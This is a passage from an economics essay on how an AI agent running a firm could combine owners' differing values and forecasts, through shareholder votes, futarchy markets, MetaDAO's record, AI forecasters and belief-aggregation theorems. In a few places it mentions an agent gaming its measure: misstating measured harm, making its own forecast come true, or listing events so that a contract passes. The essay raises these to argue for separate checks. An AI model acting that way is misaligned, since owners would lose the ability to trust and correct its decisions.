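| Own shares | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own no shares | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| All | 0.44 | 1.33 |

A weight of 0.44 means that the median respondent would give up $1 million of profit if consumers gained at least $2.3 million. Only 7.3% of respondents always chose maximum profit, while about 29% always chose lower prices. Ericson gave the latter group a weight of 4, which pulled the mean up to 1.55. As in the example firm, an agent's instructions would be very different depending on whether they were based on the median or the mean.

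The respondents' answers cost them no money, and those without shares had to imagine owning $100 worth. The sample also had too few Republicans. Perhaps most importantly, Ericson counted people equally, whereas company votes are counted by share. In another, unrepresentative group of people who said they owned shares and had taken part in an earlier finance study, the median weight was only 0.08, and 19% wanted pure profit. That median is still well above zero, and even at a weight of 0.01, consumers would gain about 200 times what the firm lost.

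The survey is also some evidence against the most optimistic version of the voting argument. If most people cared about strangers regardless of the size of their own stake, their answers should have been close to 1 or above, but most shareholders gave much lower answers.

Respondents expected a real shareholder vote to go quite differently, with a median guess of 0.02 for the winning weight. They may have underestimated how much other shareholders care, or they may have realized that the people with the most votes are unlike the average respondent.

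### Voting through funds

Most shareholders don't vote directly, because funds hold the shares for them. Hart and Zingales report that households owned 80% of American public shares when Friedman wrote and 27% by 2017. A fund manager who doesn't ask investors about their values will ignore them or guess at them. Hart and Zingales suggest polling investors or setting up index funds that promise to vote a certain way on a particular issue.

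Large fund companies such as BlackRock and Vanguard have begun to let investors choose from a list of voting policies. *How Well Do Voting Choice Policies Represent Public and Investor Preferences?* (Montagnes, Peskowitz and Sridharan, 2025) uses a survey to compare these policies with what investors want. It finds that the policies differ little on two of the dimensions that separate investors, one of which is the usual left-right political divide. Adding a policy of voting with the majority of survey respondents would make the list match investors' preferences better. An AI system might one day fill in each investor's ballot, which would make the list unnecessary.

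Competition for customers also affects how funds vote. In the model in *ESG Choice with Polarized Investors* (Persico and Ravina, 2025), large funds take moderate positions on environmental and social issues to attract customers of all political views, while small funds appeal to one side. The large funds can then impose their positions on companies. An investor with strong views may find a small fund that shares them, but that fund has little influence.

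Politicians also influence how institutional investors vote. These investors' support for socially responsible proposals is 13 percentage points lower when Republicans run a state than when Democrats run the same state. Gormley, Jha and Wang (2025), in *When the State Shapes the Vote*, explain that supporting such proposals in a hostile state can bring a backlash against both the company and the investor. According to Broccardo and colleagues, the share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in the first half of 2021, but the trend has since reversed. Swings like these are hard to explain by changes in what the funds' own investors care about.

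### Accountability

A manager who is allowed to pursue ethical goals can use them as cover for self-interest. Hart and Zingales take this worry seriously, and a vote partly addresses it because the owners, rather than the manager, choose the social goal. Hart and Zingales would require the holders of perhaps 5% of the shares to back a proposal before it goes to a vote, and would limit how much managers can spend on campaigning.

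A numerical charge makes an agent easier to check than a promise to be responsible. Anyone can see whether the agent gave up more profit to prevent a harm than the owners had charged for that harm. But somebody has to measure the harm. With a charge of 8.6, an agent that overestimated the noise from Expand by a fifth would subtract 10.3 and choose Steady. If the agent measures the harm itself, the owners will need someone else to check its measurements.

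### Owners who lose the vote, and people without one

Chloe can sell her shares if she loses the vote, but the neighbours will still have to live with the noise. If the firm instead adopted a charge of 12, Ana would lose 4 because of a concern she doesn't share. Selling wouldn't help her, because buyers would know about the charge and value the firm at 100. Later buyers would lose nothing, since they would pay the lower price. Whoever owns the firm when the market learns of a charge bears its cost, so it is fairest to settle the voting rule before selling any shares.

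The neighbours don't vote. In *Voting on Public Goods*, Dottling, Levit and colleagues compare companies, where each share has a vote, with politics, where each person has one. They find that shareholder voting can make up for weak regulation but can also hurt citizens, because it favours the preferences of the wealthy. Ericson's figures are consistent with this, since people without shares put far more weight on the environment than shareholders did. Dottling and colleagues also warn that if shareholders push companies too far from what voters want, a political backlash may undo the change. If governments could adjust policy freely, they would cancel out the shareholders' influence completely.

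### Jensen's single goal

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that it is "logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension". A manager told to increase both profit and market share has no principled way to choose when increasing one reduces the other. Jensen concluded that managers should maximize the value of the firm.

The first part of Jensen's argument is right, and it matters even more for an agent than for a manager. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because profit minus 8.6 for the noise is also a single number, and an agent can maximize it as easily as profit alone. The argument shows that the owners must state how much of one thing they would trade for another, which a list of worthy aims doesn't do.

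The harder problem is getting the owners to agree on the trade-off. Meirowitz, Pi and Ringgenberg (2021), in *Voting for Socially Responsible Corporate Policies*, show that majority voting can settle it when the owners care about profit and one social goal, because the median owner's choice then beats any other. With two or more social goals, such as less noise and better treatment of workers, a majority almost always prefers some other policy to the one chosen, as with Steady, Expand and Discount.

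This problem can't arise in Hart and Zingales' model because it has only two plans. Hart and Zingales concede that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, market value may be the best practical goal, although they want evidence before accepting that. The owners of the example firm could vote separately on a charge for noise and a charge for poor working conditions. This would give the agent two definite numbers, but a majority might still prefer a different pair.

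## Voting on values and using markets to settle facts

The agent can learn what the owners value from their vote on the charge for harm, but it still needs a probability of high demand. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed taking such estimates from betting markets. His *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007) describes futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose a measure of national welfare and traders bet on which policies will raise it. A policy becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise that measure.

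Hanson thinks democracies often adopt bad policies even though somebody knew better, and that betting markets are good at collecting what people know. His short manifesto, *Futarchy*, argues that people who know they aren't experts don't bet, while those who don't know it eventually lose their money and stop betting. Futarchy also needs a way to tell afterwards how well things went, which is easier for a firm than for a country.

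### Betting on Steady and Expand

Suppose the owners of the example firm vote to measure success by profit, minus the median charge of 8.6 from the previous section if the firm makes the noise. Steady then scores 100, while Expand scores 191.4 if demand is high and 11.4 if it is low.

The firm opens a market for each plan. In the Expand market, people trade a contract that pays the firm's eventual score, but the exchange cancels every trade if the firm chooses Steady. Buyers get their money back and sellers get their contracts back. A trader deciding what to pay therefore has to think only about the cases in which the firm expands. If traders put the chance of high demand at 0.55, the contract costs

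0.55 × 191.4 + 0.45 × 11.4 = 110.4.

The Steady contract costs 100, so the agent adopts Expand. The exchange cancels the trades in Steady and pays the holders of Expand contracts either 191.4 or 11.4 at the end of the year.

Hanson requires a clear difference in price, so that a stray trade can't decide the matter. In one of his examples, a company's charter makes the chief executive's job depend on two markets in its shares. Trades in the first market stand only if the board dismisses the chief executive, and trades in the second stand only if it doesn't. The board must dismiss the chief executive if, for 90% of the last week of a quarter, the best offer to buy in the first market is above the best offer to sell in the second.

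This differs from telling the agent to maximize market value, because the firm creates the contracts it needs and the score includes the harm. Owners who disagree with the price can still bet against it. Chloe thinks the Expand contract is worth only 65.4. If she sells a quarter of one for 27.6, her shares and her bet together will give her 29.75 whatever happens to demand, compared with 25 under Steady. As with state claims, the bet addresses her pessimism about demand but not her objection to the noise.

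### News in the decision itself

The main objection to futarchy is that the price of the Expand contract depends on what a decision to expand would reveal, as well as on what it would cause. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight compares this with the evidence on vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only slightly, if at all.

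Suppose the agent treats the market as advice and makes the decision itself. It can see the firm's order book, and the traders can't. There is a one in three chance that orders are strong. If they are, the chance of high demand is 0.8, and otherwise it is 0.2. The overall chance of high demand is 0.4, so expanding would score 83.4 on average. But traders know that the agent will expand only if orders are strong, so they will pay 155.4 for the contract. An owner who took that price as the average score from expanding regardless of orders would overestimate it by 72.

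Hanson anticipated this problem in the 2007 paper. He suggested letting insiders trade, so that prices include what they know, or having prices determine the decision. Dynomight argues that the second option doesn't solve the problem, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin, and the organizers flip the one with the higher price and cancel bets on the other. A sensible trader will pay more for B, because if other people find out that it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organizers will flip A instead, and she will get her money back.

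Something similar could happen to the example firm. Suppose every trader puts the chance of high demand at 0.4, and a survey will soon reveal demand exactly. The survey is equally likely to arrive before or after the agent decides. If it arrives first, the firm expands only if demand is high, so a buyer either collects 191.4 or gets a refund. If the decision comes first and the firm expands, the buyer collects 83.4 on average. At a price of u, buyers break even when

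½ × 0.4 × (191.4 − u) + ½ × (83.4 − u) = 0,

which gives u = 114.3. If the agent has to decide before the survey arrives, it will therefore choose Expand over Steady's 100, even though every trader thinks Expand will score 83.4.

### Fixing the timing

Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices go wrong in cases like these. They do so, he says, because people set the price first, information arrives next, and the decision comes last. He would announce the time of the decision and make it as soon as trading ends. If nobody knows the best time to decide, the market can choose at each date between expanding now, staying with Steady now, and waiting. In the survey example, expanding now is worth 83.4 and Steady is worth 100. If the survey is sure to come and waiting is free, waiting is worth

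0.4 × 191.4 + 0.6 × 100 = 136.6,

so the agent waits. An AI agent could follow this advice more easily than a board of directors, because it can open a market at short notice and act the moment it closes.

Dynomight thinks part of the problem would remain, because other traders' knowledge has the same effect as the survey. Suppose a trader gives a coin a 40% chance of heads, and the organizers will flip it only if the final price is above 50 cents. She should bid somewhat more than 40 cents, because a high final price would mean that other traders know something that makes heads more likely.

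Dynomight also proves that no payout rule can make traders always bid what they believe, as long as the exchange refunds everyone when the price is too low. Two traders might both expect Expand to score 120 if its price ends high enough for the firm to adopt it, but disagree about how it would do if the price ended too low. Both would get a refund in that case, so they bid the same amount despite their different opinions of the plan.

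One reader answered that this argument applies only to bids that don't trigger the plan themselves. A trader whose own bid will make the firm expand can't count on a refund. This suggests that prices are least reliable for plans the firm is unlikely to adopt, where errors matter less. Dynomight's theorem shows that a price can differ from what traders believe, but not that the wrong plan will win. The wrong plan does win in the coin and survey cases, but Hanson's rules on timing deal with both.

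### Adopting plans at random

Random decisions remove the bias without any rules on timing. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) give every plan some chance of adoption, however poor its forecast. If a plan's chance of adoption is φ, its contracts pay 1/φ times the usual amount when the firm adopts it. Otherwise they pay nothing, and traders get no refunds. Since φ × 1/φ = 1, contracts on each plan pay the same on average as in an ordinary prediction market. A trader who doesn't mind risk therefore does best to bid honestly, at least if she considers one trade at a time.

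The drawback is that the firm sometimes has to carry out a plan that everyone expects to be worse. Suppose Expand is forecast to score 83.4, which is 16.6 below the alternative, and the agent adopts it 5% of the time anyway. The expected loss is 5% of 16.6, or 0.83, per decision. Lowering the chance to 1% reduces the loss to 0.17, but each Expand contract must then pay 100 times the score. If demand is high, that is 19,140, far more than the roughly 100 the firm is worth. Some plans are also too dangerous to adopt even 1% of the time.

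*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests betting on something people will observe whichever plan the firm adopts. In the example firm, this could be demand. With a charge of 8.6, Expand beats Steady when the chance of high demand is above 0.492, so one ordinary market on whether demand will be high would be enough, with no cancelled trades. But if Expand meant opening a shop in another city, a firm that chose Steady might never find out whether demand there was high.

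### Traders with a stake in the result

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that most designs for such markets assume forecasters don't care which plan wins. Chloe does care, and she could sell Expand contracts until their price fell below 100. If this worked, the firm would choose Steady and the exchange would cancel her trades, so the manipulation would cost her nothing. Raising the price of Steady would be much more expensive, because she would have to pay more than 110.4 for contracts that pay 100, and those trades would stand.

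Hanson replies that other traders will correct the price. Anyone who thinks the Expand contract is worth 110.4 can buy it from Chloe at 99 and expect to gain 11.4 if the firm expands. If traders suspect manipulation, they have more reason to study the question and bet against the manipulator. Hanson cites laboratory experiments in which manipulators didn't make prices less accurate. The reply is convincing if the other traders have more money than the manipulator and believe they can push the price back above 100. If they doubt they can, they will expect to tie up their money and get only a refund.

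Thin trading is a worse problem for small firms. Hanson argues that a market that controls an important decision can't stay thin, because people on both sides will trade to get their way, and if only one side does, speculators will profit by betting against it. This makes sense for a national policy. But the choice between Steady and Expand is worth about 10 to the example firm, and nobody will spend 20 studying its customers to win part of that. The firm could subsidize a market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell and whose losses have a known limit, but it would have to earn back the subsidy through better decisions.

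### Success measures with gaps

Traders bet on the measured score, so a plan can win by doing harm that the measure leaves out. If the measure penalises noise but omits fumes, the market may favour quiet machines that burn dirty fuel. Hanson would start with a simple measure and improve it whenever someone shows a case where it gives a bad answer. He would also open a second market, on the measure as voters will define it a year later. A trader who expects the owners to add a penalty for fumes could bet that the plan will do badly on next year's measure. A clearly bad forecast in this market would block the plan.

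Hanson sees no reason to leave things out of the score because they are hard to measure. To value beautiful city centres, for example, he would ask many independent commissions to rank them and include the median ranking. He accepts that a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect everything else, but thinks traders are different because they only make forecasts. The agent that runs the firm, however, does the work itself. If its goal is a high score, it may, like the teacher, neglect whatever the score leaves out, even if the market chose the right plan.

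Owners can also use the vote on values to override the market's estimate of the facts. At a 0.55 chance of high demand, Expand earns 119 on average before the charge, so any charge above 19 makes Steady win. Ben and Chloe have 60% of the votes, so if they think the traders are too optimistic, they can set the charge at 20 even if they barely mind the noise. Hanson would have courts strike down measures that are too obviously designed to produce a particular policy. A firm could instead set its charges once a year, before anyone knows which plans they will affect.

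### From sales forecasts to binding decisions

Companies tried prediction markets long before anyone used one to run an organization. Hanson reports that markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. Google, Microsoft and the CIA also experimented with internal markets, but according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026), all of these trials were small and only some succeeded. The public markets Polymarket and Kalshi now handle billions of dollars a month, but traders are likely to bet little of that money on questions about one firm's plans.

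MetaDAO has gone further and made market prices binding. It is an organization on the Solana blockchain, owned by holders of its META token. Its pseudonymous founder, Proph3t, launched it in November 2023, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*. It also provides its futarchy system to other organizations. For each proposal, people trade the organization's token in two markets. Trades in the first take effect only if the proposal passes, and trades in the second only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is sufficiently higher in the first market.

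This is futarchy without the vote on values, because the token price is the measure of success. It therefore has the weaknesses of an agent told to raise the share price, including ignoring harm that doesn't affect the token price.

Trading was light at first. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted $2.26 million of trading in total from May 2024 and found few participants in most of the organizations. Sanctum was an exception, with 1,648 participants over four decisions, though some may have been hoping for free tokens. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* puts trading on proposals at $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $3.6 million in the fourth. That quarter, six projects also raised $18.7 million by selling tokens through MetaDAO. The organizations launched on it reached a combined market value of $69 million, excluding MetaDAO itself.

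MetaDAO's revenue then fell from about $2.5 million in that quarter to $556,000 in the next. By late July 2026, META's market value was $108 million, and Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* described competitors copying the model. The revenue comes largely from fees on token trading, so it depends more on activity in the cryptocurrency market than on the quality of the decisions.

### What MetaDAO's markets decided

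Several of the decisions were about money. The market rejected a plan to sell $6 million of new META tokens to two venture capital firms at 30–40% below the market price, as The Defiant reported in *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. This was an easy test, since selling at such a large discount would plainly have cost existing holders money, but a human manager short of cash might have accepted the deal. In October 2025, the market approved another sale of up to 2 million tokens, which raised $10 million.

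The most disputed decision closed down Ranger Finance's treasury. In March 2026, holders of the project's token accused the company of misstating its 2025 revenue to attract investors, and proposed returning its money to token holders. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and $5.04 million came out of the treasury and trading pools. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance liquidation divides opinions on futarchic markets* reports that supporters thought the decision protected investors, while critics thought the system had let uninformed people make a wasteful choice.

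Ranger later shut down. It blamed both the liquidation, which it said had upset its plans for staff and suppliers, and a hack of another platform, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance winds down* (2026). If the accusations were true, returning the money may well have been best for the token holders. Nobody can observe what the tokens would have been worth without the liquidation, so the case doesn't settle whether the traders were right. But the loss to staff and suppliers would have counted in the market only as far as it lowered the token's price.

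In another dispute, a market approved a buyout of ZKFG, the token of a trading project called Zinc, but nobody carried it out. The proposal lacked escrow documents, was unclear about who would get the intellectual property, and contained instructions that the blockchain couldn't execute. Zinc then blocked a second version, and the two sides began private talks in June 2026, as Solana Compass reported in *ZINC blocks MetaDAO buyout proposal as governance dispute heads to private talks*. A third version passed, offering holders $0.15 per token. According to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's futarchy just executed its first onchain take-private as ZKFG-008 passes*, the group behind it held a supermajority of the tokens, which made opposing it unattractive. Bargaining and ownership therefore influenced the result at least as much as the traders' forecasts did.

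MetaDAO's markets have also resisted an attack. On July 31, 2026, someone submitted a malicious proposal to Umbra, a privacy project that had raised money through MetaDAO. The market rejected it, and Blockworks' *The Market Said No* called the episode a $1.57 million stress test.

People can still overrule the markets. Any three of six key holders can remove or cancel a proposal, according to Blockworks' summary of MetaDAO's disclosures. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that a human check like this is necessary, because a proposer can write a proposal that raises the "pass" price without making the token more valuable. An AI-run firm would face the same risk if it let anyone, including its own agent, submit plans.

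### AI forecasters instead of traders

An AI forecaster could estimate the probability of high demand without a market. It has no shares to protect, doesn't need other traders to bet against, and costs little to consult about a small firm.

The accuracy of AI forecasts is no longer an obvious objection. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems (bots) with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals' lead over the best bots was small. Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one bot placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and another placed 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Most entrants skip many of the questions, though, and the spring bot also placed 33rd among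 the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of them. By July, the strongest AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

A forecaster can match the best people and still not beat a busy market. On ForecastBench, forecasters see the current market price for some questions. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters, human and AI, did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. An agent should therefore use a good market price where there is one. There usually isn't one for demand at a single café, where the realistic alternatives are the owners' guesses or a hired expert.

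The owners can ask an AI forecaster what would happen if the firm expanded, which avoids the cancelled trades that distort market prices. But the forecaster may still mistake correlation for causation, and the firm will see results only for the plans it adopts. If it always rejects plans with poor forecasts, it will never find out whether those forecasts were too pessimistic.

The forecaster should also be separate from the agent that runs the firm. An agent that predicted low demand could make its prediction come true by cutting advertising.

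### Agreeing to defer

Even a very accurate forecaster doesn't end a dispute between owners who trust it to different degrees. Suppose it forecasts demand as either "high" or "low". If an owner thinks it is right 80% of the time, whether demand is high or low, a forecast of "high" multiplies her odds of high demand by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If she thinks it is right only 60% of the time, the forecast multiplies them by 1.5. A forecast of "low" divides her odds by the same number.

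| Owner | Chance of high demand beforehand | After "high", trusted at 80% | After "low", trusted at 80% | After "high", trusted at 60% | After "low", trusted at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Chloe | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

With the charge at 8.6, Expand is the better plan if the probability is above 0.492. If all the owners believe the forecaster is right 80% of the time, they will agree on a plan whichever answer the forecaster gives, though they will still disagree about the probability. If they believe the forecaster is right only 60% of the time, Chloe will want Steady and Ana will want Expand whichever answer they hear.

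Chloe could have good reasons for choosing 60%, since the forecaster's record may come from elections and car deliveries, which are a poor guide to how well it can predict demand on one street. Ana can point to the same record and choose 80%. Neither is making an obvious mistake, and the Metaculus results don't show which of them is right about this firm.

The owners can also agree to defer before they hear the forecast. If all three trust the forecaster at 80%, following its answer has an expected score of 145.9 for Ana, 118.6 for Ben and 109.5 for Chloe. Each owner expects less from their own favourite plan (137.4 for Ana and 100 for the other two), so all three would agree. If Chloe trusts the forecaster at only 60%, she expects 91.6 from deferring and would rather keep Steady.

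## Giving the agent one combined set of beliefs and one combined set of values

Owners who can't agree to follow an outside forecaster could have the agent combine their own forecasts into a single probability of high demand and their wishes into a single scale of values. The agent would then choose as one person with those beliefs and values would. But such an agent will sometimes reject a plan that every owner wants.

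### Owners who share their beliefs

If everyone uses the same probabilities, there is essentially one way to combine their values, as the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. In his theorem, each owner has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the owner wants it. The owners and the group all prefer the plan with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of these numbers weighted by probability. The group must also be indifferent between two plans whenever all the owners are. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler explain in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the owners' utilities:

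a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

The last assumption means that the group's expected utility for a plan depends only on the owners' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two plans, each owner's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two plans, and so is the group's. A weighted sum of the owners' utilities has this property, but a product, for example, does not. Harsanyi added further conditions that rule out negative weights.

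The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. With the chance of high demand at 0.5 and the noise included, Expand leaves Ana, Ben and Chloe 2 worse off in total, so an agent that weights everyone's money equally chooses Steady. An agent that gives Ana's gain of 4 double weight gets a total of +2 and chooses Expand. Either agent would accept any plan that all three owners preferred.

### What goes wrong when beliefs differ

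Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked whether a group could combine beliefs and values separately, so that its beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any beliefs that all its members shared and to always make Pareto-optimal choices. They proved that the only procedures that meet all these conditions copy the beliefs of a single member.

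*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) shows that combining members' beliefs and values can fail even for one particular group, not only when a procedure has to work for any group. If the group maximizes expected utility and prefers whatever all its members prefer, it has to copy either one member's beliefs or one member's values. If it must also follow one member's preference when the others are indifferent, there is no solution. These results assume that the members' beliefs and values are different enough. If some members' views are blends of the others', compromises may exist.

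For example, suppose a firm has two owners. Dan puts the chance of high demand at 0.8, and Eva puts it at 0.2. Both are risk-neutral, and each cares only about their own money. Beliefs don't affect the value of certain payments, so Harsanyi's reasoning applies to plans with certain payments, and the agent must value such a plan at *a* times Dan's money plus *b* times Eva's.

A gamble might pay Dan 1 if demand is high, cost him 3 if it is low, and give Eva a penny either way. Dan expects to gain 0.2 and Eva gains a penny, so the agent has to accept. Eva's payment can be as small as we like, so if the agent gives Dan's money any weight, its own probability of high demand must be at least 0.75. Gambles at odds closer to 4 to 1 raise this minimum to 0.8, and gambles that pay Dan when demand is low show that the probability can't be any higher. The same argument with Eva's money gives a probability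 of exactly 0.2. The agent can't hold both probabilities, so it has to ignore either Dan's money or Eva's.

This problem doesn't arise as long as Ana, Ben and Chloe care only about the firm's payoff and hold fixed shares of it. They then want the same thing, so if they all prefer a plan when using their own forecasts, an agent that uses an average of those forecasts will prefer it too. The problem begins when a plan also moves money between the owners.

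### A bet that both owners want

Dan and Eva want to bet 10 with each other on demand, and arranging the bet costs each of them 1. Dan wins if demand is high. Each of them gives their own side a probability of 0.8, and so expects to gain

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5.

An agent that averages the owners' beliefs and adds up their money would refuse the bet, because the 10 only passes from one owner to the other and together they lose 2 whatever happens. An agent that adds up the owners' own valuations, as Drèze's rule does, would value the bet at 10 and accept it.

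The refusal arguably wrongs Dan and Eva, since they are adults, they have heard each other out, it is their money, and nobody else is affected. But Dan thinks that Eva will lose 7 on average, and Eva thinks the same about Dan, so each is asking an agent that works for both of them to help take money from the other. Refusing therefore doesn't deny them any gain that they could both have, and they can still bet elsewhere. An agent can also let owners bet influence instead of money, by giving more say to whichever owner turns out to be right.

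Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreements like this one spurious unanimity. Dan and Eva disagree about who should get the 10 and about who will get it, and the two disagreements cancel out. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some want the old way of life to end and think the bridge will end it, while others treasure that way of life and think the bridge will hardly change it. Mongin argues that an outside organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

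Mongin concludes only that the agreement has no weight, not that the organization should oppose the bridge. Likewise, an agent needs a separate reason to refuse the bet, such as the certain loss of 2. Mongin also explains that the impossibility proof applies the Pareto principle first to a genuine agreement and then to a spurious one. If the principle doesn't cover spurious agreements, the proof fails.

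### Counting agreement only where beliefs match

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the Pareto principle to lotteries, which they define as plans for which all the members agree on the probability of each outcome. Their restricted Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. They prove that the group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities and its utility is a weighted sum of their utilities.

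The condition determines how to combine beliefs, even though it applies only where the owners' beliefs agree. If every owner gives an event a probability of one half, they are all indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. The proof extends this to other probabilities, assuming there are enough events to compare.

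Dan and Eva disagree about demand, so the condition doesn't oblige the agent to accept their bet. Whether it refuses depends on the weights. If it averages their forecasts equally, it refuses. But the weights on forecasts can differ from the weights on money. Suppose the agent relies entirely on Dan's forecast and weights his money at 0.6 and Eva's at 0.4. The bet is then worth

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 7 = 0.2,

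and the agent accepts it as a way of moving money to Dan. The owners would therefore need to set both kinds of weight with care.

Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. They argue that society shouldn't cite the gentlemen's agreement as a justification for the duel, but they don't argue that society should stop it.

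### Bets that no shared belief could support

The restricted condition ignores some agreements that look sensible. In an example from *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor thinks the chance is only 30% but is happy to put up $1 million for half the profit. The deal would suit both of them at either probability.

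Gilboa and colleagues say that plan f no-betting Pareto dominates plan g if it meets two conditions:

- Every owner whom the choice affects prefers f, given that owner's own beliefs.
- There is at least one probability distribution that would make all of them prefer f if they all believed it.

Dan would want the bet at any probability of high demand above 0.55, and Eva at any below 0.45. No single probability would make both of them want it, so the bet fails. The agent can work this out without knowing what either of them believes. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a bet always fails if the people making it start with amounts that don't depend on the outcome and only pass money between themselves. By this standard, Ana and Chloe were betting when they used their shares of Steady to trade state claims with each other.

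The example firm's fixed offer, in which Ana pays Ben 4 and Chloe 8 in return for Expand, does better. All three owners accept it on their own forecasts. At a shared probability p, Ana gains if p is above 0.61, Ben if p is above 0.38, and Chloe if p is above 0.27. All three would gain at Ana's forecast of 0.7, so the offer passes, and the agent can treat their agreement as a good reason to expand.

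The test has a loophole. Suppose Dan and Eva's contract also paid each of them 1,000 if demand rose a hundredfold, which neither thinks possible. A shared belief in that event would make the contract attractive to both, so it would pass. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on the list of events. They still allow beliefs that no owner holds, because if some owners must be wrong, all of them may be. An agent that drafts contracts and lists the events could add such an event to make a contract pass, so someone else should check the list.

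The test also can't serve as an objective function. It doesn't favour refusing Dan and Eva's bet, because both of them prefer the bet. It leaves the two options unranked, so the agent needs a default, such as doing nothing. An agent with a single probability also can't always follow the test. The gambles in the two-owner proof pass the test, because Eva gets her penny whatever happens, so the agent's probability would again need to be both 0.8 and 0.2.

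### Checking every belief between the owners'

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, offer a reason to refuse the bet. In their story, two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, argue over whether a pillow has a natural filling, and each is 90% sure of being right. They bet $100. Because they have to cut the pillow open to find out, they agree that the winner will spend $50 on a new one. Each expects to gain $35, but together they are certain to lose $50.

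Brunnermeier and colleagues count every weighted average of the members' beliefs as reasonable. One outcome is belief-neutral superior to another if its total expected welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. Dan and Eva's reasonable beliefs run from 0.2 to 0.8. If the agent weights their money equally, the bet loses 2 under all of these beliefs, so refusing it is belief-neutral superior.

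A second version doesn't require weights on the owners' money. An outcome is belief-neutral inefficient if, for every reasonable belief, some other feasible outcome would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. At a probability of p, the bet gives Dan an average of 20p − 11 and Eva an average of 9 − 20p. If they didn't bet and Eva paid Dan 20p − 10 (a negative amount means Dan pays Eva), each would be better off by 1. This is true for every p, so the bet is belief-neutral inefficient. Not betting is efficient, because any payment between them would then help one only by hurting the other.

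This criterion does not rank Steady against Expand. Expand changes the owners' total by 180p − 80, which is −26 at Chloe's probability and +46 at Ana's. Ana's offer passed the no-betting test because one shared belief supported it, but this criterion requires the same answer under every belief considered. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a government not to intervene. An agent that runs a firm can't follow that advice, because keeping Steady is also a decision.

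Brunnermeier and colleagues set aside people's own expectations because they assume the planner knows that some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. They exclude disagreements that come from different prior beliefs, like those in the example firm. But Dan and Eva will lose 2 between them whatever the source of their disagreement, so the case against their bet doesn't require the planner to know that anyone's beliefs are distorted. Their motive does matter, because the bet benefits them as a pair if each would pay more than 1 for the fun of betting. The agent can find this out by asking them.

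### Two ways to pool probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's weighted average is called a linear pool. A geometric pool instead raises each owner's probability to the power of that owner's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add to 1. With shareholdings as weights, the linear pool of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 is 0.495, and the geometric pool is 0.496.

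The two methods give nearly the same result here, but they respond differently to news. Suppose the firm has a slightly disappointing week, and all three owners agree that such a week is 1.25 times as likely if demand is low. If the agent pools linearly and then updates, it gets 0.440, which is below the 4/9 needed for Expand. If each owner updates first and the agent then pools linearly, it gets 0.446 and expands. A geometric pool gives 0.441 in either order. This is useful for an agent that constantly receives news, because its choice wouldn't depend on when it last asked the owners for their opinions.

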